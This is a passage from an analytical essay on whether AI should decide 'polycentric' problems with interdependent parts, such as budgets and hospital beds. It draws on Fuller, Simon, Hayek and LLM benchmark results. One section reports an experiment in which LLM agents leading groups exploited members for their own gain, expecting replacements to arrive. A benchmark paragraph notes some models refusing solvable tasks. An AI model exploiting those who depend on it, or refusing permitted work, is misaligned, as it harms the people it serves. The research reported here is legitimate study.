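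That average leaves out which parts affect each other, which also matters. Kauffman thought that climbs were almost the same length whether the K parts affecting each part were its neighbours or picked at random. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, review later work that found otherwise, and show that the two patterns give different numbers of peaks even when K is large. *An analysis of NK and generalized NK landscapes* (2013) also reports that, for the same N and K, the number of local peaks varies with the pattern and is larger when neighbouring parts interact. Two budgets with the same number of projects and interactions can therefore differ in how easily an official gets stuck.

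### How the interactions are arranged

A climb can also fail by taking too long. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues, 2026) collects results on how many improving steps a climb can take before it reaches any peak. The table gives the worst cases for n yes-or-no decisions. The last column assumes the climber always chooses the quickest route.

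| Arrangement of the interactions | Longest possible climb | Shortest climb |
|---|---|---|
| None | n | n |
| A tree, with no closed loops | n(n + 1)/2 | n |
| Triangles that all share one part | Exponential in n | At most 3n − 1 |
| Pathwidth of three (explained below) | Exponential in n | Exponential in n |

The triangles show that density can be a badly misleading measure of how polycentric a problem is. If a city has to decide on a tram line and 40 pairs of neighbourhood projects, and each project interacts with its partner and with the tram, there are 81 decisions and 120 interactions, under 4% of the possible pairs. With the weights that Cohen and colleagues choose, a climb can take more than ten million steps, compared with at most 3,321 for any tree of the same size. Adding more triangles makes the graph sparser and the longest climb longer.

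A real city is unlikely to meet this worst case, because it requires interactions that grow elevenfold from each set of four projects to the next, until some are more than a billion billion times stronger than others. Kaznatcheev and colleagues show that the size of the values also limits the length of a climb. If a city counts benefits in whole millions and the total can only range from 0 to 500 million, no climb can take more than 500 steps.

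The tram problem is also easy for someone who looks at it as a whole. Once the city has decided about the tram, the projects fall into 40 separate pairs with four options each. Working through them twice, once with the tram and once without, takes 320 checks. Treewidth, a measure from graph theory, indicates how many decisions someone has to consider at the same time. To find it, one puts the parts of the problem into overlapping groups and links the groups into a tree. Every two parts that interact must share a group, and the groups containing any given part must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that keeps that group as small as possible. A problem whose interactions form a tree has a treewidth of 1, the tram problem has 2, and 20 projects that all interact with one another have 19.

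When treewidth is low, methods that treat the problem as a whole can find the best solution efficiently, even with many parts. Improving one part at a time is not guaranteed to be efficient. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) construct problems where every sequence of such improvements from a particular starting point is exponentially long. Pathwidth is a stricter version of treewidth in which the groups must form a single line. Since these problems have a pathwidth of only three, whole-problem methods can solve them efficiently. The same budget might therefore be easy for an AI agent that passes all of it to a suitable solver and hard for one that keeps revising a draft line by line. Experiments are needed to find out how well AI systems perform as coupling increases.

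Treewidth is less useful when a single limit connects everything. Suppose a city can fund 10 of 20 projects that cost the same and don't otherwise interact. Funding any one leaves less money for the others, so a graph that includes the budget has a line between every pair of projects and the highest possible treewidth. Yet the city only has to rank the projects and fund the top 10. It is best to record a shared limit separately from the interactions between values, because a ranking can deal with the limit but not the interactions.

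Treewidth is also difficult to calculate. Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)*, explain that exact calculation is practical only for graphs with no more than dozens of parts. They instead estimated upper and lower bounds for 25 real networks with thousands to millions of parts. Treewidth was generally too high for the methods that need it to be low, though it was much lower in road, transport and power networks than in social ones. A city with 20 projects could calculate its exact value.

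### Strong and weak interactions

Treewidth depends only on which parts interact, while Simon's idea of near-decomposability also accounts for how strongly they interact. A system is nearly decomposable if interactions within its groups are strong and those between groups are weak. Simon compares it to a well-insulated building, where thin partitions divide each room into cubicles and thicker walls separate the rooms. Temperature differences between cubicles in the same room even out within hours, while differences between rooms last for days. In the short run each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run only its average temperature affects the others.

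If a hospital worked like this, each ward could allocate its own beds from day to day, and the wards would only need to share how many were free. This would split one large search into several small ones, and an AI agent could do the work for a single ward without predicting much about the rest of the hospital.

Whether an interaction is weak enough to ignore depends on how good an approximation one wants, as Simon says of his own measure. For a decision, it also depends on how close the options are. In the city example, a gain of 1 from combining A and C would bring that pair to 11, still below the 12 for B and C, but a gain of 3 changes the decision. So a fixed cut-off for "weak" could be too strict for one budget and too lax for another.

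Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common, and gave prices as an example. He held that the price of a commodity depends significantly on only a few other prices and on overall measures such as the average price level. Fuller's aluminium example suggests the opposite. Both could be right, since many of the repercussions may be tiny, but a body that sets prices needs to know which ones are not. Simon made an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to most of the economy. He also conceded that we might fail to notice complex systems without this structure because they would be too hard for us to understand. The interactions officials are best at listing may therefore make a problem look less polycentric than it is.

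No single figure from these measures would be a safe threshold for delegation. An official would learn more from a list of the strongest interactions, any shared limits, and any decision that, once made, lets the rest be made separately, as the tram does. A rougher check, which doesn't require all 190 estimates, is to take a few sensible complete plans, change one item in each, and ask whether anything else should now change. If the answer is nearly always no, the coupling is probably weak, at least among plans like those.

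### Urgency and the last bed

Hospital triage is a hard case because the word covers two decisions that differ greatly in how much one patient's case affects another's. A nurse first rates how urgently a patient needs care, using signs such as breathing, pulse and pain. This rating may be difficult and uncertain, but it is hardly polycentric, because a man's chest pain is no less urgent when a woman with a head injury arrives.

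Giving out the last bed is a polycentric problem, because the right decision about the man depends on the woman's condition. It may also depend on whether someone on the ward can go home, and on who is in the next ambulance.

If the hospital always gives the bed to the most urgent patient, it can decide from the ratings alone, just as a ranking is enough to allocate a budget among equal-cost projects. The ratings are not enough when the value of a bed depends on where the other patients are. Placing an infectious patient in a four-bed bay may put the other three beds out of use. Moving a recovering patient to another ward may free a bed tonight but take one that a surgeon needs tomorrow.

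The bed shortage can also affect the ratings. A doctor who knows that the score decides who gets the bed may rate her own patient a little higher on a busy night. The rating then depends on who else is waiting, and an AI trained on such scores would learn about the shortage as well as about illness. Even so, a rule that gave "triage" a single degree of polycentricity would be wrong about at least one of the two decisions.

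### Framing and splitting

Rating and allocation can be given one name or two, so the degree of polycentricity may seem to depend on who describes the problem. Kaznatcheev and colleagues give a partial answer with an example where doing neither of two things is worth 1, doing either is worth 2, and doing both is worth 3. Those values can be described with or without an interaction. An interaction is needed when the value of both, minus the value of each alone, plus the value of neither, is not zero. Here the result is 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0, so no interaction is needed. For the bus route and the cycle path it is 7 − 6 − 5 + 0 = −4, so one is needed.

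When all the parts are yes-or-no decisions that interact only in pairs, this calculation produces a unique smallest graph. Any other pairwise description must include at least the same interactions. Two analysts who agree on the parts and the values must therefore also agree on which pairs interact.

They can still disagree about what the parts are. Simon notes that where one stops dividing a system is "somewhat arbitrary". The city could describe its problem as a single choice among three packages, which leaves no separate choices to interact. But the difficulty would remain, because the number of packages grows quickly with the number of projects. With 20 projects and money for ten, the city would have 184,756 packages to compare.

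The analysts can also disagree about which effects to include, and no calculation can reveal an interaction with something they leave out. In Fuller's railway case, a graph of the lawsuit would show one crossing and no interactions, while a graph of the whole line would connect all the crossings.

Someone could exploit this by splitting a decision to get it under a limit. Suppose a city lets AI agents act alone only on problems without interactions. A department asks three agents to score one project each, then funds the two with the highest scores, A and B. Each agent has followed the rule, but none has considered how A and B interact. Splitting a decision over time can have the same effect. A hospital that considers each patient on arrival faces only one yes-or-no question at a time, but it may have no bed left in the evening for someone who needs it more than the patients it admitted that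 morning.

Splitting a task makes sense when the interactions it cuts are weak, like those between the rooms of Simon's building. In the city example, the split cuts an interaction of −4, while the separate scores differ by at most 2. Whoever enforces the limit should therefore measure coupling before anyone divides the task, and should include every decision that draws on the same money or beds. To prevent a similar evasion, European procurement law forbids public bodies to split a contract just to keep it below the value at which the rules apply. But a contract's value is easier to check than a budget's coupling, and the department that wants to delegate will often be the one that knows which projects interact.

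## Whether the argument about courts applies to AI

Fuller's limit applies to the procedure courts use, which an AI need not follow. Fuller thought that for polycentric problems "there are only two suitable methods: managerial direction and contract". A football coach uses managerial direction when he puts Jones in at quarterback and moves the other players to suit. The two museums would use contract if they agreed on a division between themselves. Neither method guarantees anyone a hearing, so neither requires a clear issue to argue about.

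An AI that assigns hospital beds is much closer to the coach than to a judge. It has no duty to answer each patient's arguments unless someone imposes one. Fuller's argument applies directly only when an AI replaces a court, a tribunal or an arbitrator, because in those cases the legal system has promised the people affected a hearing. Limits on AI elsewhere need other reasons. Fuller's account of managerial direction is not an obvious source of them. *The Principles of Social Order* (1983), a review of his collected essays, notes that the account appears "somewhat curiously" in a paper on irrigation and tyranny.

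### The case for an AI manager

Strong coupling can be a reason to put one decision-maker in charge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a business with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times as much a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs all the cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value the manager could realise without headquarters. With two cafés, central ownership is sure to produce more value if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. For example, if managers could realise a fifth of the value alone, central ownership would be sure to produce more value once coordination raised the return on effort by more than 60%.

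Human headquarters often miss this benefit because they cannot attend to everything. If there are N cafés and headquarters can handle only K of them, the condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). For ten cafés, with α still a fifth, a headquarters that can handle two needs a multiplier above 6.2, while one that can handle all ten needs a multiplier above about 1.24. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K. They point out that even in 2025 a model could take in hundreds of pages at once and look up further records as needed.

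An AI could also hear from far more people than a court could. It could read a statement from every patient and every ward before each allocation. It could ask Fuller's furniture maker how he would respond to a three-cent and a five-cent rise in the price of aluminium, and recalculate after reading his replies. A court would take so long to gather this evidence that the price would change again before it finished.

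Someone who still wants a limit could argue that AI would find poor combinations, that it would lack the necessary knowledge, or that people lose something even when the result is good. Fuller's aluminium example has elements of all three objections, but each needs different evidence and would justify a different limit.

### The computing argument

1. Solving a polycentric problem means finding decisions that work well together.
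2. As coupling increases, an AI becomes less able to find them.
3. Beyond some degree of coupling, its decisions will be too poor to rely on.
4. An AI should not decide problems beyond that point alone.

Experiments can test the second premise, at least on problems with checkable answers. Judging the third requires a standard for what counts as "too poor", which depends on the stakes and on who would decide instead. Even if both premises are true today, the limit they support would move whenever AI systems improved or gained access to better solvers.

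Polanyi made an early version of this argument against human planners. Festré (2019), in *Michael Polanyi's vision of economics*, reports that in 1948 Polanyi called central economic direction impossible because a central authority can adjust far fewer relations than a system whose members adjust to one another. His argument drew on the "span of control", for which the management writer V. A. Graicunas had proposed a formula in 1933. Under this formula, a manager with n subordinates has n(2ⁿ/2 + n − 1) relationships to manage, including those among pairs and larger groups. Five subordinates make 100 relationships and ten make 5,210.

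The formula counts every possible relationship, including those that don't affect a decision. If ten wards interact only in pairs, a bed manager has 45 interactions to estimate, and many may be close to zero. Polanyi's argument is therefore strongest for a whole economy and much weaker for a hospital. It is also the part of his case that faster machines weaken most.

### The information argument

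1. A good joint decision depends on facts about each person's circumstances and wishes.
2. Much of this knowledge lies scattered among people who may be unable to put it into words, and whoever sets the AI's objective may leave some of it out.
3. The AI cannot collect what is missing before it has to decide.
4. People who have the knowledge should therefore keep the decision, even if the AI calculates perfectly.

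The danger of an incomplete objective needs separate discussion, because an AI can know a fact and still give it no weight. The rest of the argument goes back to Polanyi and the economist Friedrich Hayek.

Polanyi, in *Society, Economics, and Philosophy*, contrasts central direction with mutual adjustment, in which each part responds to the others without orders from above. His first example is a sack of potatoes. Engineers with a cross-section of every potato could plan for weeks and still not pack them as tightly as shaking the sack would. His second is a soccer team whose players must wait for their captain's radio instructions before each move. They would be paralysed against a team whose players watched one another and responded.

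Polanyi thought central direction was right for tasks that can be divided in stages into smaller and smaller details, as when a commander's plan passes down through the ranks. He mocked the Spanish anarchists who tried to run railways without timetables. This role for central direction is narrower than the one Fuller gave it, since a problem that divides neatly into stages is not very polycentric.

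Their football examples can still both be right. Fuller's coach picks the team before the match, when he knows the players and has time to compare line-ups. Polanyi's captain has to direct the players during the match, when play changes faster than his orders can reach them. An AI that reallocates beds each evening is like the coach, but one that tried to tell every nurse what to do for the next five minutes would be like the captain. Faster communication would help, but it can't remove every delay. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that Mars rovers have to act on their own because signals from Earth take minutes to reach them.

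In the 1920s and 1930s, Ludwig von Mises argued that planners could not calculate without market prices for capital goods, and Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set prices itself. Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) objected that no single mind is ever "given" the data such a board would need. A shipper may make a living from knowing which vessels are about to sail half empty, but that knowledge is worthless by the time it reaches a ministry. *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) distinguishes data from knowledge. Income and credit scores are data that a planner can collect. Economic knowledge depends on who holds it and where, and it can be tacit, meaning that its holder may not be able to state it.

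Polanyi, like Hayek, opposed central planning, but he criticised Hayek's indifference to mass unemployment and wanted governments to reduce unemployment much as John Maynard Keynes had proposed. So one can accept most of the information argument and still leave some decisions to a central authority. For example, an AI might divide a hospital's budget among the wards and let each ward choose how to spend its share.

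### Whether AI reopens the planning debate

People have expected computers to settle this argument before. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* recounts how Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide cybernetics network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, which worried Washington so much that the CIA created a taskforce. Lange later described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". That is a good reply to the objection that planners calculate too slowly, but faster computers don't help if nobody has entered the data they need.

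Current AI can obtain some of the figures itself. The economist Acemoglu (2023) suggested that even if Hayek was right about decentralisation, AI may have changed the debate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain that AI systems digitise old records, extract unspoken skills from transcripts and sensor data, and find patterns that no person could. They think Walmart's sales data may now reveal more about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream than a local shopkeeper would know. They also describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used an expert system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. That example is weaker evidence because running a cookie shop is one of the easiest jobs to write down.

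Their model supports Hayek's conclusion when local knowledge cannot be transferred. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with headquarters. They also concede that AI may struggle with rare cases and unusual preferences, although they expect these to make up a shrinking share of decisions.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to their paper, Goldfarb argues that the same technology could have the opposite effect. In a franchise, the manual already covers much of the local work, while headquarters holds the unspoken knowledge about marketing and supply chains. An AI that gave restaurant owners this knowledge might let them leave the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and command economies, though he leaves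 that question to specialists.

Hayek still has supporters in the AI industry. DBx (2026), on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, quotes a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report in which the AI company Thinking Machines says central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and privately held. DBx adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. The comparison goes too far, since an abacus could not have worked out when a shop should bake.

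Much of the disagreement is about scale. Hospitals already allocate beds by managerial direction, and hardly anyone wants them to use a market instead. The information argument there is only about what the bed manager knows that the AI doesn't. A nurse who knows that a patient lives alone up three flights of stairs could type that in, but she may find it harder to explain why another patient doesn't look right to her.

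People may also have reasons to mislead the AI, and reading more would not fix this. Suppose an AI divides the Timken pictures according to the values the museums report. If the reports are honest, it finds the division worth 17. But the Gallery could claim that the pair is worth 20 to it, not 14. The AI would then give it both pictures, and the true total value would fall to 14. If the Gallery had to pay for what it claimed, it would have less reason to exaggerate. This is one reason even a very capable planner might still use something like prices.

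### The participation argument

1. The people a decision affects are entitled to a meaningful part in it.
2. A person's part is meaningful only if they can address what the decision depends on and the decision answers what they say.
3. When an AI settles a highly polycentric problem as a whole, each person's outcome depends on everyone else's case, so nobody has a clear issue to address.
4. An AI should therefore not decide such problems alone, however good its decisions are.

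This comes closest to Fuller's own reasoning, and an AI that reads ten thousand statements does not meet it. Fuller observes that even a legal right to equal airtime gives a campaigner no formal assurance that anyone will listen. A patient's statement might change one number among thousands, and she might never find out whether it made a difference. Consultation and appeals could give her more influence, depending on what she can challenge.

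The first premise is the weakest, because a bed manager never promised patients a hearing, so giving the job to an AI would not take one away. The objection that patients should have had a say all along applies to the manager too.

Where the entitlement exists, as before a benefits tribunal, better results do not cancel it. Polycentricity then matters. An AI deciding whether a bank overcharged a customer could hear his evidence and respond to it point by point, but an AI dividing a fixed fund among thousands of claimants could not give each of them a separate issue to argue in this way. Unlike the computing argument, this objection will not weaken as AI improves.

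### Agents that bargain

Fuller's other method might avoid some of these objections. Each person could have an AI agent that bargains on their behalf, instead of one AI directing everyone. The agents would keep what they know about the people they represent, and each could refuse a bad deal.

Bargaining can also find solutions that changing one thing at a time would miss. In the museum division worth 16, swapping pictures would leave the Gallery no worse off, because it values each picture at 10 on its own, and the Metropolitan would gain 1. Two agents could agree on that swap in seconds, but they would do less for people outside the deal, such as the furniture maker affected when two firms settle a price for aluminium.

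An agent might also use its authority for its own benefit. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, October 2026) studies this in an experiment where language models play a game. The paper uses "polycentric" in Ostrom's sense, for a system with several centres of authority.

Each of the ten simulations had 30 agents running on the model GPT-6 Luna. An agent on its own paid a fee of 1 per round. Agents in a group split a single fee, but each member except the group's leader, called its centre, lost 0.6 per round by giving up control. The centre could also take 0.4 per round from any member it chose. Membership was fixed for five rounds, after which exploited members had to leave. Half the simulations began with all the agents in one group and half with all of them independent. Each simulation ran for 20 five-round periods.

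The risk of losing members is supposed to deter the centre from exploiting them. The game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, so a centre that exploits one member for a whole period gains about 1.96 on average. If that member then leaves and nobody replaces them, the centre pays a larger share of the fee from then on. By the paper's formula, the centre loses about 2.26 this way in a group of seven, 1.70 in a group of eight and only 0.11 in a group of thirty. Joining is worthwhile only in groups of at least three, so in theory groups of three to seven are both worth joining and safe from exploitation.

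| Result | Everyone starts in one group | Everyone starts independent |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Members' rounds under exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from grouping | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Other members' share | −4.4% | 8.1% |

Several groups existed side by side at some point in every simulation, but they did not last. Groups grew past seven, exploited their members, lost them and formed again. When everyone started in one group, members ended up worse off overall than if they had stayed independent. The theory assumes that a lost member stays lost, but in the simulations, centres could recruit replacements and former members often got the chance to return. Some centres wrote that they were counting on this.

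The rate of exploitation also depended on the model. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave 1,988 of Luna's decisions about exploitation to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol. Sol began new exploitation in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's explanations for holding back mostly concerned higher future fees, while Sol's explanations for exploiting stressed that replacements would soon arrive. The two models were almost equally willing to lead, so willingness to lead was a poor guide to how an agent would behave as leader.

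These agents pursued their own payoffs and represented nobody, so the results do not show how an agent would treat a patient it worked for. The game also had no interactions like those between the paintings. But its conditions were unusually favourable to the members. Every act of exploitation became known, leaving was compulsory, and anyone could act alone for a known fee. Contract protects people through their power to refuse, and here the centres lost too little when members refused. A patient who needs a bed tonight has even less power to refuse.

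### Whether human institutions do any better

Theil defends courts by arguing that polycentric problems are hard for every decision-maker, and the same defense can be made for AI. It works best against the computing argument, because people also settle for the first arrangement that no single change would improve. An AI that sometimes misses the best allocation is a poor choice only if the bed manager misses it less often.

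One reply to the argument that an AI lacks the information to decide polycentric problems is that a human planner would lack it too. The strength of this reply depends on who would otherwise decide. An official in a distant head office lacks the same local knowledge as the AI and probably reads less, but a nurse on the ward has that knowledge. When the alternative is a market or a negotiation, no single person has to know everything, so showing that a human planner would also fail does not answer the argument.

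The reply is weak against the participation argument when people have been promised a hearing. If benefits officers never read claimants' letters, claimants lose little in practice when an AI ignores the letters too, but the officers arguably should be reading them.

Human institutions also differ from one another in ways that copies of one model may not. A hundred bed managers will each make different mistakes. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues raise the possibility that formally separate centres running on the same model would tend to decide alike, though they did not test it. If so, many AI decision-makers would offer less protection than many people.

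### Limits that better technology would not remove

If the computing argument were the only good one, all the limits on delegation would be technical. Some lawyers take roughly this view of machine decisions in general. They argue that people have a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, so objections about bias or dignity amount to demands for a better machine. In *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026), Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, challenges both this argument and a popular argument for human judges. The title refers to Hercules, the ideal judge imagined by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

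Cox starts from normative uncertainty, uncertainty about what one ought to do even when all the facts are known. Many people prefer human judges because a human can give the real reasons for a decision. Cox imagines a judge who is evenly torn between two legal theories, each of which treats the other's ruling as a serious mistake. He might rationally toss a coin. But both theories condemn a ruling that rests on a coin toss, so he should not mention it. He will instead publish reasons that support whichever side won the toss, which are not the reasons he acted on.

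That removes one apparent advantage of human judges, but perhaps not the one Fuller cared about most. He wanted decisions that could meet the test of reason, and the losing party can still examine a judge's published opinion and appeal.

Cox then argues that a right to a "better" decision is of little use when nobody is sure what better means. The standard way to build a machine is to pick the most plausible theory and program that, which she thinks is irrational for two reasons. First, if the favoured theory permits either ruling and its rival permits only one, the machine may choose the ruling the rival forbids, even though both theories permit the other. Second, this approach ignores how serious each mistake would be. One ruling may be a minor mistake under a theory with a 90% chance of being right, while the opposite ruling is a huge mistake under its 10% rival. Following the favoured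 theory then risks the huge mistake to avoid the minor one. No simple formula can replace this approach, because rival theories may not measure mistakes on the same scale.

She concludes that the useful question is what "scope of choice" is appropriate, meaning how much to settle at once, rather than whether humans or machines decide better. Designing a standard AI settles a great deal at once, because its rules or objective will govern every case it handles. That may suit a self-driving car, which has no time to deliberate. But part of a judge's job is to consider hard cases one at a time, and a narrower choice usually requires less information.

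Deciding a polycentric problem one part at a time ignores the interactions between the parts. But settling the parts together does not require settling every future problem in the same way. A hospital could let an AI allocate all of tonight's beds at once and still reconsider next month how much weight to give urgency, waiting time or the chance of recovery. Fixing those weights permanently would be a much larger decision than allocating one night's beds requires.

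## How AI performs on interdependent problems with checkable answers

Many experiments come close to testing whether AI finds worse combinations of decisions as the decisions become more interdependent. Researchers give a language model a problem with several constraints, such as drawing up a schedule, and a program checks whether the answer meets them all, so there is no dispute about what counts as correct. But adding constraints usually gives the model more requirements to keep track of and also makes those requirements interact more. If scores fall, it is unclear which change caused the drop.

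### Accumulating requirements

Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asking them to write short texts that obey one to 12 constraints. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The test combines 36 types of constraint into 4,527 prompts, and a program checks each constraint separately.

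When a prompt contained k constraints, the average share of them that models met closely followed 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1). The formula gives 72% for one constraint, and each further constraint multiplies the rate by 0.922. For eight constraints it gives 40.8%, and the measured figure was 40.7%. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to 12 were off by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

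Yet models satisfied all eight constraints only 5.7% of the time. A large gap between meeting each constraint and meeting all of them can arise even when the constraints don't interact. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that if a model meets each of m constraints independently with probability p, it meets them all with probability pᵐ. A model that is 99% reliable on each of 100 constraints would meet them all only 37% of the time.

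Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so knowing that a model had broken one constraint did little to help predict whether it had broken another. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The few strong correlations had mechanical causes. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences tends to fail both the sentence-count rule and the rule that the sentences' first letters spell a word.

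The pooled figures do not fit a model in which each constraint is met independently at the same rate, though. Raising 40.8% to the eighth power gives about 0.08%, far below 5.7%. The average probably hides large differences between models. If one of the 15 models met each constraint 95% of the time and the other 14 met each 37% of the time, the average would still be about 41%, but the group would satisfy all eight constraints about 4.5% of the time, almost entirely because of the one good model. The real models did differ widely. GPT-5.5 first fell below 50% complete success at seven constraints, while 12 of the 15 did so at three or fewer.

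Some models also failed many constraints at once for reasons unrelated to the constraints. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the solvable tasks they failed. Other models used up their output limit on reasoning before finishing the answer. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second with a limit of 16,384 tokens (words or fragments of words) instead of 4,096.

The design also filtered out much of the coupling between constraints, because a program discarded combinations that no text could satisfy. It discarded about 32% of combinations with four constraints and 98% of those with 12. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how requirements accumulate, but weak evidence about polycentric problems.

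Attempts to fix the decline had modest effects. Telling models to plan first made no consistent difference. Letting them correct their answers, or giving them five attempts and counting a prompt as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the number of constraints they could handle by one or two at best. If a model succeeds a fifth of the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts should produce at least one success 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The actual gain from five attempts was about two-fifths of what independence predicts, because models tended to fail the same prompts each time. A bed manager who asks an AI for five allocations might likewise find the same mistake in all of them.

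Scores fall as a task gains more parts, even when the parts don't affect each other. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, lists of independent rules for replacing words in meaningless text. It could apply about 37 rules with 95% accuracy, or about 18 when every word needed replacing. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports a similar pattern when one prompt contains many separate items to process. Success falls gradually and then collapses, and the order of the items makes little difference. When scores fall on tests that add constraints, researchers need to account for this effect before attributing the decline to interactions between the constraints.

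### Adding constraints that interact

In *R-ConstraintBench*, Jain and Wetter (2025) tried to separate the effect of interacting constraints from the effect of long chains of dependent tasks. Nine models had to schedule projects with up to 200 rules about which tasks must finish before others start. The researchers then added periods when equipment was unavailable, earliest start times and deadlines, and pairs of tasks that must not overlap. Finally, they restated this kind of problem as a data-centre move, with server racks to transport and only one forklift.

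The scores below, from 0 to 1, are the share of valid schedules, with more weight on problems that have more ordering rules.

| Model | Ordering rules only | All types of rule | Data-centre move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.956 | 0.924 | 0.661 |
| o3 | 0.886 | 0.931 | 0.214 |
| Grok 4 | 0.982 | 0.183 | 0.483 |

Jain and Wetter conclude that interaction between constraints is the main bottleneck. Grok 4's large drop in the second column supports this conclusion, but GPT-5's score fell very little and o3's rose. The extra rules also made the problem longer and changed its nature, since with ordering rules alone a model only has to put the tasks in an allowed order. The last column is even harder to explain by interaction. Between the two versions with every type of rule, o3's score fell sharply while Grok 4's more than doubled. If interaction alone determined the scores, they should have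 moved in the same direction.

Long chains of steps can reduce accuracy in other tasks. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested procedures in which a step needs a result from further back, and most models lost more accuracy as the distance grew. In these procedures, a later step may depend on an earlier one, but not the reverse. In the division of the Timken pictures, the right place for each painting depends on where the other goes.

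### Why some domains are so hard

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 200 optimisation tasks, 20 in each of ten domains. The models had to give the solution directly, without using code or a solver, a program built to find the best combination. Gurobi, a commercial solver, had already proved what the best solution to each task was. GPT-5.2-pro did best, with feasible solutions to 65.0% of the tasks. Those solutions averaged 95.2% of the optimal value, but the model came within 0.1% of the optimum on only 30.5% of all tasks.

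GPT-5.2-pro found feasible solutions to every facility-location task, where the solver chooses which warehouses to open and which customers each should serve. It found none for crew assignment, where the solver divides workers' hours among jobs. All six models together found one feasible crew assignment in 120 attempts.

Coupling is an obvious explanation. In crew assignment, an extra hour on one job leaves fewer hours for the others and may also make workloads uneven. Tso and colleagues describe these constraints as densely interacting, so that each is easy to satisfy alone but hard to satisfy with the rest. They describe the constraints in production planning, where models choose how much of each product to make, as relatively independent, and 83.3% of solutions to those problems were feasible.

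But the models' mistakes suggest a different explanation. In project planning, the second-hardest domain, the most common error was giving a task too little time, which breaks a rule about that task alone. Tso and colleagues attribute most failures in project planning and crew assignment to misreading how the problem works. These two domains produced 2,758 of the 4,314 violations in the test. In bin packing, also a hard domain, models put items into bins that did not exist. By contrast, 76.7% of job-shop schedules were feasible, even though the jobs compete for the same machines. An error that almost every model makes on almost every task may also mean that the description was unclear.

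Solution quality is better evidence that the models have difficulty with interactions. None of the 102 feasible facility-location solutions came within 0.1% of the optimum, and their median cost was 9.41% above it. The models probably opened cheap warehouses and assigned nearby customers to them. Each choice is sensible on its own, but the cheapest combination depends on how fixed costs, delivery costs and capacity trade off. In production planning, by contrast, 68 of 100 feasible solutions were within 0.1% of the best. This pattern has exceptions, since models often found the optimal rota in shift scheduling.

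Models were also unreliable at evaluating their own solutions. GPT-5.2-pro misstated the value of its solution in 22 of the 200 tasks, once giving 2.3 times the true figure. A manager choosing between allocations proposed by an AI should have a separate program recalculate the totals.

### Feasible but bad schedules

For *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) rewrote 1,132 established scheduling problems in ordinary English and gave them to 13 models. GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 55.9% of them, and GPT-5.4 for only 3.7%. The two versions are dated seven weeks apart, so a difference in ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

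The prompting conditions probably explain part of it. The prompts required models to output only the schedule, with no visible reasoning, code or tools, and the models ran on their default settings. This favours a model that reasons internally before answering. On a subset of 470 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 8.5% when it answered directly and 39.6% when it could write code for a solver. Its score on the job-shop problems in that subset rose from 0% to 100%. GPT-5.4 could evidently represent the interactions in those problems, even though it could not write a valid schedule without code.

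Wording also mattered. GPT-5.5 solved 84.0% of the same 470 problems in plain wording but 61.5% when Sharma and Sharma renamed the tasks and paraphrased and reordered the rules, without changing the coupling. By contrast, *OPT-Engine* (2026) found that when DeepSeek-V3.2 had to translate problems into mathematical form, harder wording made little difference to its accuracy, while a few simple extra constraints reduced it.

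The table gives GPT-5.5's results on all 1,132 problems with the more varied wording.

| Type of problem | Average number of constraints | Valid schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse rostering, one week | 30 | 91.2% |
| Nurse rostering, four weeks | 107 | 63.8% |
| University timetabling | 157 | 4.8% |
| Project scheduling, one way to do each task | 322 | 22.0% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 696 | 98.1% |
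| Project scheduling, several ways to do each task | 740 | 56.7% |

The number of constraints is a poor guide to difficulty here, since GPT-5.5 did best on job-shop scheduling, which had nearly 700 of them. This result doesn't show that coupling is no obstacle, because even though the jobs compete for every machine, a valid schedule is easy to find when it can be as long as needed.

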